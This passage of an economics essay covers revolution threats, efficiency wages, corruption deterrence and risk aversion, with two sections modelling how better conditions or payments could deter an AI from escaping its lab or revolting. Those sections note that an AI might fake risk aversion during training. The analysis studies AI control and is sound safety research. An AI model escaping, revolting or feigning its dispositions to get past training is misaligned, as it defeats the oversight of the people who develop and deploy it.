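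Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many occurred within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. They compared these counts with the share of seats that Whigs and their Radical allies won in 1831, controlling for earlier election results, local support for reform, patronage and economic conditions. Each additional riot nearby was associated with an increase of 0.47 percentage points in the reformers' share.

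The average constituency had between nine and ten riots nearby. Across England the reformers' share rose from 42.9 to 56.6 percent, and Aidt and Franck estimate that the riots alone would have raised it to 48.1 percent. They call this about half of the increase, though it is closer to two fifths. When they instead compared constituencies that had more than one riot nearby with similar ones that had one or none, the riots appeared to add about 14 points to the reformers' share in the affected places.

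Riots might have been more common where people already favoured reform, or where they opposed it. Aidt and Franck therefore predicted the number of riots near each constituency from its travel time to Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began before spreading along the main roads. They estimated an effect of about 2.5 points per riot. For an average constituency that would be around 24 points, far more than the whole rise in the reformers' share, so the direction of the effect is better established than its size.

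Two other checks suggest that the effect is real. The number of riots near a constituency did not predict its result in the 1830 election, which took place before almost all of the riots. Riots 50 to 75 km away had no detectable effect on the 1831 results, as one would expect if voters were reacting to what they had seen themselves.

The rioters, however, gained nothing from the Act. It raised the electorate from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, and farm workers were still excluded. Aidt and Franck think frightened voters wanted to satisfy middle- and upper-class dissidents who might otherwise have used the unrest to start a revolution. This departs from Acemoglu and Robinson's basic model, in which extending the vote to a group too small to give the poor a majority does nothing to make future payments credible. They suggest that adding a middle class to the model would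 allow such gradual reforms.

The election results have a larger limitation as evidence on whether untargeted benefits encourage cooperation. They show that a threat of revolt made voters more willing to support a concession, but not that the concession made anyone less willing to revolt. The voters could have been wrong to expect that it would.

Bond prices come somewhat closer to measuring the concession's effect. Aditya Dasgupta and Daniel Ziblatt found that yields on British government bonds rose before the reform and fell immediately after it passed, as Aidt and Franck (2019) report in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*. Investors apparently thought the danger had receded. But the end of a two-year constitutional dispute might have reassured them even if they had never feared a revolution.

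### Other reasons for extending the vote

Aidt and Franck's 2019 study also weakens the case that fear was the main motive. They examined the House of Commons vote of 22 March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. They looked at how the votes of the 466 English members present related to violent unrest, peaceful campaigning and the members' own interests.

Urban violence and peaceful agitation for reform were each associated with more votes for the bill when analyzed separately. When Aidt and Franck analyzed them together, only peaceful agitation and petitions still had a statistically significant effect. Rural violence had no detectable effect in either case, perhaps because many members spent the winter in London, away from the Swing riots. The vote was so close that even a small influence could have decided it. Aidt and Franck calculate that moving every member from low to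 high exposure to urban violence would have won the bill another eight to eleven votes, though this estimate comes from the analysis that left out peaceful agitation.

Persuasion and fear are hard to separate in these data. In May 1830 more than 100,000 people attended a meeting in Warwickshire. A crowd of that size shows politicians both what the public wants and how many people an organiser could bring onto the streets. Petitions are better evidence of persuasion, since signing one takes little courage or coordination.

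Self-interest is easier to identify, because the bill listed in advance which places would gain or lose seats. It would increase the number of county seats, and members who held such seats were 27 percentage points more likely to support it than other members. Some politicians evidently had reasons to vote for reform that were unrelated to revolution.

Another explanation is that the elite's values changed. Acemoglu and Robinson object that the writings of Rousseau and Paine had circulated widely in Europe by the early decades of the nineteenth century, yet Germany and Sweden became full democracies only amid the unrest of 1918 and 1919. The local pattern in the 1831 election is also evidence against a slow change in values as the whole explanation, since such a change probably would not have followed the riots from one market town to the next. But the pattern does not rule out sympathy,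 because voters who saw desperate labourers nearby might have concluded that the political system was unjust. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values mattered more in extending the vote to British women, whose campaign posed no serious threat of revolution.

Competition between parties may have contributed too. In 1867 the Conservative leader Benjamin Disraeli passed a wider extension of the vote than the one his party had helped defeat a year earlier. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that he was simply seeking votes, because the reform increased the electorate by 145 percent in the boroughs but only 45 percent in the counties, where the Conservatives were strongest. The Conservatives lost the next election. Acemoglu and Robinson think both parties saw reform as inevitable and wanted to control its terms. If so, party rivalry would explain the details of the reform more than the reform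 itself.

Politicians' statements about their motives do not settle the matter. In November 1830 the prime minister, Earl Grey, told the House of Lords that his reform aimed "to prevent the necessity of revolution." Acemoglu and Robinson cite this remark to support their theory, but Osborne (2017), commenting on their paper, argues that they misinterpret Grey. Grey was also addressing reluctant aristocrats, so he had good reason to stress the danger of refusing reform.

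In *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, Aidt, Leon and colleagues support the theory with evidence from political transitions in nineteenth-century Europe and in Africa, as well as Britain. They report that credible threats systematically led to reform. Fear of revolt was probably one important cause among several, and its influence seems to have varied even between stages of the same reform.

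### When the mechanism fails

A benefit that depends on the existing order does little to prevent revolt if revolutionaries could provide it for themselves after winning. They can give themselves the vote and tax what is left of the economy. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor accept the vote only because a revolution would destroy so much. If a revolution in the two-period example destroyed half of all income instead of 60 percent, each poor person would get 18.75 per period by revolting and 18 by voting, so democracy would no longer prevent a revolt. The benefits most likely to discourage revolt are those the winners would struggle to rebuild, such as a trading relationship that depends on foreign partners' trust in the current government.

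The concession must also be large enough to make revolution unattractive to the poor. If the rich could hide their income so easily that the highest workable tax rate was 20 percent, voting would give each poor person only 14 per period, less than the 15 they would get from revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that revolutions are harder to prevent where the poor have little to gain from democracy.

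Their model treats the poor as a single decision-maker. It assumes that the winners of a revolution can deny a share to anyone who stayed at home, so nobody gains by leaving the fighting to others. In a real uprising, one labourer's choice hardly affects whether the government falls. The government's pensions and protections therefore give each labourer almost no reason to stay out, even if they make the poor as a group better off under the existing order.

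Small-scale cheating is a more basic problem because it leaves the existing order intact. In a large country with the example's incomes and taxes, a poor person who secretly avoids the 40 percent tax keeps an extra 4 and still receives the payment of 12. As in the equal-gain case, evaders and taxpayers gain equally from the payment, so it can discourage evasion only if evaders risk losing it if caught.

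## Benefits that cheats are more likely to lose

Firms, like tax authorities, catch some cheats. A worker who "shirks", or does almost no work, may be fired, and so can expect to collect the wage for a shorter time than a diligent worker. A raise for the whole staff is therefore worth more to diligent workers than to shirkers.

### How a raise for everyone can deter shirking

*Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device* (Shapiro and Stiglitz, 1984) sets out the standard model. All workers are alike. Each earns a wage w and either works, which takes effort e, or shirks, which takes none. Workers discount the future at a rate r and leave for reasons unrelated to effort, such as moving house, at a rate b. The firm catches shirkers at a rate d (q in the original paper) and fires them. If d is 0.25 per year, the firm takes four years on average to catch a shirker. Vu is the value of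 being unemployed, including the prospect of finding another job.

The value of the job to a shirker, Vs, satisfies

rVs = w + (b + d)(Vu − Vs).

The left-hand side is the yearly return that someone with discount rate r would want from an asset worth Vs. The right-hand side is what the job yields, which is the wage minus the expected loss from becoming unemployed. A diligent worker bears the cost of effort but loses the job only at the rate b, so the value of the job to that worker, Vn, satisfies

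rVn = w − e + b(Vu − Vn).

Subtracting rVu from both sides of each equation and rearranging shows how much better each worker's position is than unemployment:

Vs − Vu = (w − rVu) / (r + b + d)

Vn − Vu = (w − e − rVu) / (r + b).

The worker chooses effort if Vn is at least as large as Vs, which means that

(w − e − rVu)(r + b + d) ≥ (w − rVu)(r + b).

Cancelling what the two sides have in common leaves d(w − rVu) ≥ (r + b + d)e. Dividing by d gives the no-shirking condition:

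w ≥ rVu + (r + b + d)e/d.

The term rVu is the steady yearly income that would be as good as being unemployed, and the wage has to exceed it by a premium of (r + b + d)e/d. If r is 0.05, b is 0.10, e is 10 and d is 0.25, the premium is 0.40 × 10 / 0.25 = 16. If d is 0.05 instead, the premium is 0.20 × 10 / 0.05 = 40. In both cases, 10 of the premium makes up for the effort. The remaining 6 or 30 makes the job worth keeping, and this part grows fivefold when the firm catches shirkers a fifth as often.

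The same figures show why a raise for everyone can encourage diligence. A permanent raise of 1 a year is worth 1/0.15, or about 6.7, to a diligent worker. It is worth 2.5 to a shirker if d is 0.25 and 5 if d is 0.05, so the diligent worker gains about 4.2 more in the first case and 1.7 more in the second. If the firm never catches anyone, the raise is worth 6.7 to both, which is the equal-gain case.

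Impatience and high turnover also raise the necessary wage. An impatient worker cares more about the ease of shirking now than about losing the job later, and one who expects to leave soon has little to lose by shirking.

### What a dismissed worker can expect

A high wage does not deter cheating if a dismissed worker can earn the same elsewhere the next day. One firm could solve this by paying more than its rivals, but if that is profitable for one firm, it is profitable for all of them, and the advantage disappears once they all do it. Shapiro and Stiglitz show that unemployment then becomes the deterrent, because higher wages reduce the number of people firms want to employ, and a dismissed worker has to wait for a vacancy.

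Let u be the unemployment rate and z the unemployment benefit. The no-shirking condition for the whole economy is then

w ≥ z + e + (e/d)(b/u + r).

With the same figures as before, d at 0.25 and no unemployment benefit, firms must pay at least 32 when unemployment is 20%, 52 when it is 10%, and 92 when it is 5%. As unemployment approaches zero, the required wage rises without limit. Each extra unit of unemployment benefit raises the required wage by one unit, because workers lose less when they are dismissed.

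The model leaves out the stigma of being fired. Its workers are all identical, so a new employer learns nothing bad about an applicant from an earlier dismissal. Outside the model, fired workers could lose much more because of a poor reference, so a lower wage would be enough to deter cheating.

In Shapiro and Stiglitz's model, firms fire shirkers instead of cutting their pay, because a worker on lower pay would shirk again. *Moral Hazard and Unemployment in Competitive Equilibrium* (Rey and Stiglitz, 2024) revisits this choice with firms that can base pay on imperfect signals of effort. How large a pay cut a worker will accept before quitting depends on conditions elsewhere in the market, which the model determines together with wages. Depending on conditions, firms respond to a bad signal by cutting pay or by firing the worker, and sometimes the same economy could settle into either practice.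 Rey and Stiglitz also find that obstacles in the labour market can reduce unemployment. Shapiro and Stiglitz had reached a related conclusion in 1984, that a small tax on turnover is desirable because fewer vacancies make the threat of dismissal more serious.

### Better conditions and the wish to escape

The same algebra fits Carlsmith's remark that better working conditions may discourage an AI from escaping. Suppose that an improvement is worth B per year to the AI, and that b is now the rate at which the laboratory would retire it in any case. Repeated escape attempts would end its stay at an additional rate h, either because it gets away or because the laboratory catches it and withdraws the improvement. The relative gain is

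B/(r + b) − B/(r + b + h) = Bh / [(r + b)(r + b + h)].

An AI that tries to escape therefore gives up a fraction h/(r + b + h) of what the improvement would be worth if it stayed.

Suppose the AI discounts the future at a rate of 0.05 per year and the laboratory retires its systems after two years on average, which makes the retirement rate b equal to 0.5 per year. If attempts succeed at a rate of 0.05 per year and the laboratory never notices the failures, the AI gives up 8% of the improvement's value by trying. If the laboratory also catches the AI at a rate of 0.45 per year, the AI gives up 48%. To deter an AI with a gap of 9, the improvement would have to be worth about 59 per year in the first case and about 10 in the second.

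Short careers also weaken the incentive to stay. If the laboratory replaced its systems every two months, the share would drop to about 8% even at the higher detection rate. Such an AI is like a worker who is about to leave anyway, unless it also cares how the laboratory treats its successors.

### The price of an honest official

Gary Becker and George Stigler had proposed a similar remedy for corrupt police officers and other enforcers in 1974. The economist Ben Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, reduces their argument to a single period. An official earns w and could earn v in another job. If the official takes a bribe, the government finds out with probability d and dismisses the official, who then earns v and does not keep the bribe. Otherwise the official has both the wage and the bribe. Honesty and corruption are equally attractive when

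w = d × v + (1 − d) × (w + bribe),

which rearranges to

w − v = ((1 − d)/d) × bribe.

To deter a bribe of 100, the government must pay officials 400 more than other employers would if it catches one corrupt official in five, and 1,900 more if it catches one in twenty. These amounts follow from the earlier formula for benefits that cheats receive less often, where the gap is (1 − d) × bribe and the two probabilities differ by d, the chance that a corrupt official is caught.

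Premiums of that size are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested that the government sell the job. An official who pays an entry fee of 400 and then receives a premium of 400 ends up with no more than the market wage. But anyone the government dismisses for corruption loses the fee, so the threat of dismissal still deters corruption.

The fee could even save money on audits. If the government audits a quarter as often, it can deter the same bribe by raising the fee from 400 to 1,900. However, a government holding 1,900 from each official could profit by dismissing honest ones without cause. Olken therefore concludes that the best probability of an audit is above zero, even though enormous fees with almost no audits would save the most on auditing.

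Many applicants could not raise such a sum anyway. Acemoglu (2024) notes in *Efficiency Wages* that employers can instead hold back part of workers' pay until later in their careers. This creates the same temptation for the employer, who can falsely accuse a worker of shirking just as the deferred pay comes due.

The chance of detection may depend on how many colleagues are corrupt. In one of Olken's examples, it equals the share of officials who are honest. If 60% are corrupt, d is 0.4 and deterring a bribe of 100 requires a premium of 150. If only half are corrupt, a premium of 100 is enough. A department that pays a premium of 100 could remain mostly honest or mostly corrupt, depending on where it started. A temporary raise or crackdown that brought the corrupt share below half could have a permanent effect, because the old premium would then be enough to keep officials honest.

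### Deterrence and gift exchange

Higher pay might also improve behaviour through gift exchange, in which workers return an employer's generosity, as the workers in DellaVigna and Pope's key-pressing experiment seem to have done. Gift exchange requires no risk of detection and should work even on an employee's last day, whereas deterrence requires both a risk of detection and something to lose afterwards. An official who has paid Becker and Stigler's entry fee has received no gift but still has a reason to refuse bribes.

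Evidence from ordinary workplaces rarely separates the fear of losing a good job from other reasons for behaving well. Acemoglu describes a 1991 study in which Cappelli and Chauvin compared one car manufacturer's plants. Union rules made the company pay the same wage everywhere, so the job was worth most where other employers paid least. Plants in those places dismissed fewer workers for disciplinary reasons. This fits the theory, because their workers had more to lose. But the workers may also have felt well treated compared with their neighbours, or the plants may have had better applicants to choose from.

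In another 1991 study, Krueger found that company-owned fast-food restaurants paid more than franchised ones and raised pay faster with length of service. A franchise owner keeps the profits, so they have more reason to supervise closely than a salaried manager does. If owners do supervise more closely, the higher pay at company-owned restaurants is making up for weaker supervision, as Shapiro and Stiglitz would predict. This is evidence about what employers do, but not about how workers respond.

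Surveys have a similar weakness. Employers say they avoid cutting wages because effort would fall, but it could fall as easily because workers resent the cut as because they are less afraid of being fired.

### Audits and pay

Corruption allows sharper tests, because the risk of detection sometimes changes while pay stays the same. In 1996 the city of Buenos Aires began cracking down on corruption in its public hospitals. *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003) tracked the prices hospitals paid for basic, identical supplies, since a purchasing officer who takes kickbacks tends to overpay. Prices fell by 15% in the first nine months. They rose again as monitoring slackened, but stayed 10% below their original level.

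Di Tella and Schargrodsky then compared purchasing officers by how far their pay exceeded what they could expect to earn elsewhere. In Becker and Stigler's model, this premium has no effect without audits and little effect when audits are so thorough that stealing is hopeless at any wage. It should matter most when auditing is moderate.

The results broadly fit. Without accounting for changes in monitoring, Di Tella and Schargrodsky found no relationship between the premium and prices. In the last phase of the crackdown, when monitoring was moderate, a 10% higher premium was associated with prices about 2.5% lower, relative to the period before the crackdown. In the first phase, when monitoring was intense, the estimate was only about 1% and could have been due to chance. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the later one, so the difference between the phases is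 uncertain. Olken thinks the study may be convincing but probably doesn't settle the question.

An audit deters cheating only if it has consequences. Olken's field experiment on village road projects in Indonesia raised the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% in some villages. Missing spending on the roads fell from about 28% to 19%, so a good deal of theft continued even though those villages knew the auditors were coming. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages they visited, but most were procedural failures, such as missing receipts, rather than proof of theft. In both models, d has to be the chance that a cheat is detected and then dismissed, which can be far lower than the chance of an audit.

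Some village officials also switched to favouring relatives when hiring, which the auditors did not check. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head became 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road, compared with the change for other villagers.

### Deterrence by the prospect of future theft

An official may value a post for future bribes and thefts as well as for the salary. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2012), in *Corruption Dynamics*, tested whether the prospect of this illicit income also discourages officials from stealing now. They call this the "golden goose" effect, after the fable of the farmer who kills the goose that lays golden eggs.

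The evidence comes from India's rural employment scheme, which entitles each rural household to 100 days of paid work a year. Local officials stole from it mainly by reporting work that nobody had done. On 1 May 2007 the state of Orissa raised the scheme's daily wage from 55 to 70 rupees, which made each invented day more profitable. About 30% of projects paid by output instead, and their rates did not change. Officials running those projects could steal no more from them than before, but many had daily-wage projects coming up and so had more to gain by keeping their posts. If the risk of losing future gains deters theft, theft from the projects that paid by output should have fallen.

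Niehaus and Sukhtankar compared official records with interviews of the households named in them, across 215 village councils. After the daily wage rose, theft from output-based projects fell by about 78 rupees per council per day, from an average of 102. It also fell relative to neighbouring Andhra Pradesh, which had not raised its daily wage. Officials with no daily-wage projects ahead of them reported more invented days of work on their current ones. By Niehaus and Sukhtankar's rough calculation, total theft rose by 64% less than it would have if the higher wage had been temporary.

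The size of the effect is uncertain because Orissa had few output-based projects, but its direction is harder to explain in other ways. Gratitude cannot explain it, since the raise went to labourers, not officials. Officials also don't seem to have simply stolen as much as they wanted. If they had, past opportunities to steal should have reduced theft as much as future ones, and they did not consistently do so.

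Punishment was rare in Orissa, and usually meant suspension or transfer to a worse post, but it could still deter because officials had so much to lose. Niehaus and Sukhtankar estimate that officials' illicit earnings were 150 to 1,100 times their wages. Even at 150 times, doubling an official's salary would raise the total value of the post by less than 1%, so a large pay rise may be trivial compared with what the official already steals.

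In their model, permanent audits reduce what officials can expect to steal in future, which gives them less reason to protect their posts. A temporary crackdown leaves those expectations unchanged, so it can reduce theft by more than the same audits would if they were permanent. A short trial may therefore overstate how much permanent audits would reduce theft.

### Pay and corruption in Hong Kong and Europe

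Recent studies with larger samples mostly find less corruption where pay is higher. *Do Higher Civil Servant Salaries Limit Corruption?* (Bris, Caballero and Stouraitis, 2025) compared 90 government departments in Hong Kong between 1974 and 2019, a period with 2,196 prosecutions of officials for corruption and 933 convictions. One to three years after a department's average pay rose by 10%, prosecutions fell by 2%, convictions by 10–18%, and the total value of bribes that its staff sought or accepted by 4–5%.

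The relationship broke down around 1997, when Britain returned Hong Kong to China and people had reason to fear that enforcement would weaken. It returned once it became clear that enforcement had not weakened. We would expect this if salaries work as a deterrent, because a salary deters corruption only if officials believe that corruption puts it at risk. But the handover unsettled much else in Hong Kong, so other explanations are possible. Nobody assigned pay at random either, although Bris and colleagues adjusted for differences in departments' opportunities for corruption.

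Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026) come closer to an experiment in *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption*. In eleven EU countries, mayors' salaries jump by about 15% on average when a town's population passes certain thresholds. They compared towns just above and just below these thresholds, using data on 2.4 million public contracts. They scored each contract from 0 to 1 for warning signs of corruption, such as a single bidder or a very short deadline.

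At the 25 thresholds where only politicians' pay changed, the score fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, though that estimate is based on only 165 municipalities. Across all 97 thresholds the fall was only about 5%, but many of those thresholds also trigger other changes, such as larger grants from central government. Romania's introduction of new salary thresholds in 2018 is evidence that pay has a real effect, because a difference in scores then appeared at population levels where there had been none.

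But the improvement may have little to do with deterrence. Italy and Portugal limit the number of terms a mayor can serve, so mayors in their final term cannot run in the next election. If higher pay worked by making mayors want to keep their jobs, it should have affected these mayors less. Klasnja and colleagues found signs that it affected them about as much as others, which suggests that higher pay mainly attracted different candidates. They treat this as tentative because the evidence comes from only two countries.

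There is also contrary evidence, including a study of Peruvian mayors in which higher pay led to worse results. People who want favours can respond to higher pay by offering officials larger bribes or by threatening them.

### Ghana's doubled police salaries

The clearest failure comes from Ghana, where the government doubled police salaries in July 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads. *Do Higher Salaries Lower Petty Corruption?*, by Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang, compares Ghana's police with its customs officers, whose pay had not gone up in the same way, and with officials in Burkina Faso. The data come from records that lorry drivers kept on the route between the port of Tema and Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso, and cover 2,147 lorries and more than 45,000 stops between 2006 and 2012. The drivers all had their papers in order, and they noted each stop, how long it took and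 what they paid.

After the raise, police spent 19% longer pressing for each bribe than expected from the comparison with customs officers, and the average payment at a stop rose by 25–28%, or roughly 25 cents. Police let more lorries through without payment, 19%, up from 10%. But they also stopped lorries more often, so the number of bribes per journey hardly changed and drivers paid more in total.

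Weak detection is an obvious possible explanation. The IGC's *Can raising salaries reduce police corruption in Ghana?*, a summary by the research centre that funded the study, notes that the raise came without an equivalent increase in enforcement. The average bribe was just under a dollar. By Becker and Stigler's formula, deterring a bribe of that size would take a premium of about $1,000 if each bribe carried a one in 1,000 risk of dismissal, and about $100,000 if the risk were one in 100,000. According to anecdotal reports, drivers had occasionally managed to get officers fired, so the risk was probably not zero, but it may well have been too small for a doubled salary to matter.

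This would explain why bribery did not fall, but not why it rose. If police face no risk of losing their jobs, a higher salary doesn't change what they stand to gain or lose by taking a bribe, so Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang's model predicts no change. Gift exchange doesn't explain the rise either, because officers grateful for the higher salary should have demanded less. Officers who had taken bribes only to bring an unfair wage up to a fair one should also have demanded less.

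Part of the rise could come from comparing police with customs officers, whose bribes fell after July 2010. Bribes to police had also been rising relative to customs bribes since 2008, though not in the year just before the raise. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang still found an increase when they compared stops by the same lorry in both countries, and found none when they tested for one as if the raise had happened a year earlier. Even if the earlier trend explains the whole rise, the higher salaries did not reverse it.

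Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang favor the explanation that the raise changed the income officers thought they should have. A taxi driver in Accra suggested this to them, saying that better pay had made policemen more important people, who now needed the kind of income that important people have. Officers' relatives may also have expected more from them. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang doubt that family pressure was the main cause, since they would expect its effect to appear mostly when drivers lacked the right papers and were easy to extort.

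Another possible explanation comes from Bris and colleagues' version of the Becker–Stigler model, in which a better-paid official has more to lose and so needs a larger bribe to justify the risk. Such an official would ask for more and pass up small bribes, which fits both the larger payments and the extra lorries that passed free. It fits less well with the additional stops, and it assumes officers took the risk of dismissal seriously. The drivers recorded payments and minutes but not what officers feared or felt they deserved, so their records cannot show which explanation is right.

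## How added wealth changes the appeal of not cooperating

A raise that police officers keep even if they take bribes resembles the equal-gain case, except that it also makes them richer. Most people care less about an extra sum of money the more they already have, so a benefit can change how tempting it is to cheat even if cheats never lose it.

Economists describe this with a utility function, u(w), which gives the value an agent places on having wealth w. The value of one more unit of wealth is called marginal utility, and for most people it falls as wealth rises. A common example is u(w) = ln w, the natural logarithm. Under it, every doubling of wealth adds about 0.69 to utility, so going from 10 to 20 is only as good as going from 1 to 2.

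An agent with diminishing marginal utility is also risk-averse, meaning it prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. With log utility and a wealth of 10, it would refuse an even chance of winning or losing 5, because falling to 5 would lower its utility by 0.69, while rising to 15 would raise it by only 0.41.

As such an agent grows richer, it cares less about both the money it could gain by cheating and any money it could lose. Whether extra wealth encourages cooperation therefore depends on what the agent is risking.

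### Penalties that are not monetary

Suppose an agent with log utility can steal 1 unit of money, and the expected penalty from guilt, disgrace or prison is 0.3 units of utility. If the agent has a wealth of 1, the theft adds ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69 units of utility, so the agent steals. If it has a wealth of 10, the theft adds only ln 11 − ln 10 = 0.10 units, so the penalty deters it.

A gift of 9 would therefore make the poorer agent honest, even if it could keep the gift after stealing. Before the gift, theft is worth 0.69 − 0.3 = 0.39 more than honesty. The gift adds 2.30 to the value of honesty and only 1.70 to the value of theft, and this difference of 0.60 is larger than theft's original advantage. A gift of about 1.9 would be enough.

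This works only if the amount the agent can steal stays the same. If it could always steal as much as it already owned, the theft would double its wealth and be worth 0.69 no matter how rich it was. A promotion that doubled both an official's wealth and the bribes on offer would not change how tempted the official was.

### Gambling with money

Suppose the same kind of agent can earn a sure 4 by honest work or try a fraud that has an even chance of leaving it with 10 or 1. The sure 4 has a utility of ln 4 = 1.39. The fraud has an expected utility of 1.15, the average of ln 1 and ln 10, so the agent chooses honest work.

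If someone gives the agent 20 regardless of what it does, it must choose between a sure 24 and a fraud with an even chance of leaving it with 21 or 30. The options are worth 3.18 and 3.22 to it, so it now prefers the fraud. Failure would cost it only an eighth of its income, compared with three quarters before the gift. Any gift larger than 2 would make it prefer the fraud.

A smuggler who risks only a fine or a confiscated cargo may be in this position. Giving smugglers money would make them less eager for the profits, but it would also make their losses easier to bear, and the second effect can be larger.

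Severe poverty can reverse this result. Suppose someone needs 5 to pay the rent and cares only about avoiding eviction. Honest work brings in 4, while the fraud offers an even chance of 10. This person will try the fraud, even though the log-utility agent would not. A gift of 1 removes the reason to gamble because honest work then covers the rent. Log utility does not capture this effect because it has no threshold at which a little more money suddenly matters a great deal.

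### Agents whose taste for risk does not depend on wealth

There is also a utility function under which the gift makes no difference to a choice between monetary gambles. It is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where α measures how strongly the agent dislikes risk. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion. Adding a gift of g to every outcome multiplies each term e^(−αw) by the same factor, e^(−αg), so whichever option was better before the gift is still better after it.

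The table shows the guaranteed sum that each kind of agent would value as much as the fraud. The agent chooses the fraud if that sum is higher than its honest income.

| Type of agent | Before the gift (honest income 4) | After a gift of 20 (honest income 24) |
|---|---|---|
| Log utility | 3.16 | 25.10 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion, α = 0.2 | 3.70 | 23.70 |
| Risk-neutral | 5.50 | 25.50 |

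After the gift, the agent with constant absolute risk aversion values the fraud at exactly 20 more and still works honestly. A risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average payoff, chooses the fraud both before and after the gift.

When the penalty is not monetary, wealth still affects whether an agent with constant absolute risk aversion will steal. With α at 0.2, stealing 1 raises the agent's utility by 0.148 if its wealth is 1 and by 0.025 if its wealth is 10. An expected penalty of 0.1 units of utility from guilt or disgrace would again deter only the richer agent.

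### Paying an AI that dislikes risk

*Risk-Averse AIs* (June 2026), from the research organisation Forethought, recommends that developers train AI systems to have roughly this attitude to money and computing power. Training might leave an AI with goals its developers never intended, and the AI might see revolt as its only hope of achieving them. The proposal is to pay the AI and, after some vetting, let it spend the money as it likes, so that it has something to lose by revolting.

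The main example sets α at 0.01, with wealth in dollars. The AI thinks a revolt has a 50% chance of success. Success would bring its utility practically to 1, the most this function allows, and failure would leave it with nothing, so revolt is worth 0.5. If the AI cooperates, it thinks there is only a 51% chance that humans will pay the promised sum, x. Cooperation is therefore worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. For an AI that discounts the future at 10% a year, that is equivalent to receiving about 10 cents a day.

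A risk-neutral AI with the same chance of success would want more than half of the universe's resources, even if it were certain that humans would hand them over. If it thought there was a 51% chance that they would, it would want about 98% of the resources.

The general formula is

x > (1/α) × ln(qc / (qc − p)),

where p is the chance that a revolt succeeds and qc is the chance of payment if the AI cooperates. A large enough payment exists only if qc is greater than p, so the AI must think payment more likely than a successful revolt. If it gives a revolt a 90% chance and payment a 95% chance, about $294 is enough. If it gives payment an 89% chance, no sum is. *Risk-Averse AIs* accepts that an extremely powerful AI may be too confident of victory for any deal, and hopes that humans can first make deals with weaker ones.

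These payments are partly targeted, because the AI forfeits them if its revolt fails. Suppose instead that humans missed some failed revolts, and that the AI could then expect its pay as confidently as if it had cooperated. In the $394 example, no payment would be large enough if humans missed more than about 4% of failures. A more trusting AI, which put the chance of payment at 90%, would need about $81 if humans noticed every failure and $135 if they noticed half. If they noticed none, no payment would work, because the AI could revolt and still collect its pay whenever it failed.

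*Risk-Averse AIs* favours constant absolute risk aversion partly because growing savings would not make the AI more willing to gamble. An AI with log utility might refuse a gamble at first but accept it after accumulating enough pay, like the agent that turns to fraud after receiving 20. Log utility also has no upper limit, so if the AI could keep some savings after a failure, a big enough prize would justify even a revolt unlikely to succeed.

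An AI can also be too risk-averse. Suppose it can cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99% chance of getting away with it. The AI in the example would cooperate, but one eight times as risk-averse would steal the $10. Developers who push risk aversion too far might therefore prevent revolts but encourage petty theft.

It is unclear whether developers could reliably instil the right attitude to risk, because they can train an AI on choices between small sums but cannot safely train it on real opportunities to seize power. *Risk-Averse AIs* reports early experiments in which language models that learned risk aversion at low stakes largely, though not completely, kept it at astronomically high stakes. These results are encouraging, but an AI that already had ambitious goals could pretend to be risk-averse until training ended.

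### Young people who lost disability benefits

Most crimes put both money and freedom at risk, and people's attitudes to risk do not follow a single formula, so we cannot tell from theory alone whether making people richer reduces crime. Giving people cash may also lead them to work less, which could increase crime for reasons that have little to do with how much they value money. The most useful studies make it possible to partly separate the effect of need from the effect of work.

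A change in American disability benefits made one such study possible. Supplemental Security Income (SSI) supports disabled children in poor families. Until 1996, nearly all of them stayed on the programme when they turned 18. A law enacted on 22 August that year required officials to reassess them at 18 under stricter adult rules, and those who failed lost nearly $10,000 a year. In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith compared people who turned 18 shortly before that date with those who did so shortly after. The later group were 36 percentage points more likely to lose SSI, but the two groups should otherwise have been similar.

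The table shows their estimates of how losing SSI because of the new rules affected people over roughly the next two decades.

| Outcome | Without removal | With removal |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal charges per person | 2.04 | 2.50 |
| Charges for crimes that bring in money | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| Other charges | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| Chance of spending time in prison in a given year | 4.7% | 7.6% |
| Chance of earning over $15,000 in a given year | 11% | 16% |

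Charges for crimes such as theft, burglary, fraud and prostitution rose by 60%. Other charges rose by about 10%, which could have been due to chance. We would expect this pattern if people who lost their benefits turned to crime because they needed the money.

Losing benefits also led some people to find work, and these people rarely had more than one charge for a crime that brings in money. Benefits may have kept a few people out of steady jobs that would have steered them away from crime. But losing benefits made people about twice as likely to be charged with such a crime as to reach steady earnings, so the effect of need was much larger than the effect of work.

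The benefit was partly targeted, because the government suspends SSI when a recipient goes to prison and ends it after a year there. People who had already lost SSI therefore had less reason to avoid prison. If this had been the main cause of the rise in crime, violent crimes that carry prison sentences should have risen too, even when they brought in no money. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith found only an imprecise 20% increase in violent charges other than robbery, mostly among men who also faced charges for crimes that bring in money. They cannot rule out some deterrent effect, but they think it was much smaller than the effect of need.

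Many people who lost SSI also lost Medicaid, the public health insurance that usually came with it. But untreated illness does not seem to explain the results, because the effect of losing SSI was no smaller where and when poor adults could get Medicaid without it.

The effect also lasted longer than a simple model of wealth would predict. By 2007–2012, many people in the comparison group had left SSI for other reasons, and the gap between the groups in the chance of receiving it had shrunk from 45 percentage points to 14. Yet the effect on the chance of being charged with a crime that brings in money had grown from 3.6 to 5.7 points. Some people who turned to crime when they were young and short of money evidently continued, perhaps because a criminal record made it hard to find work. Others had no earlier charges and had worked until the recession that began in 2007. Restoring the money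 at 30 might therefore do much less to reduce crime than letting people keep it at 18.

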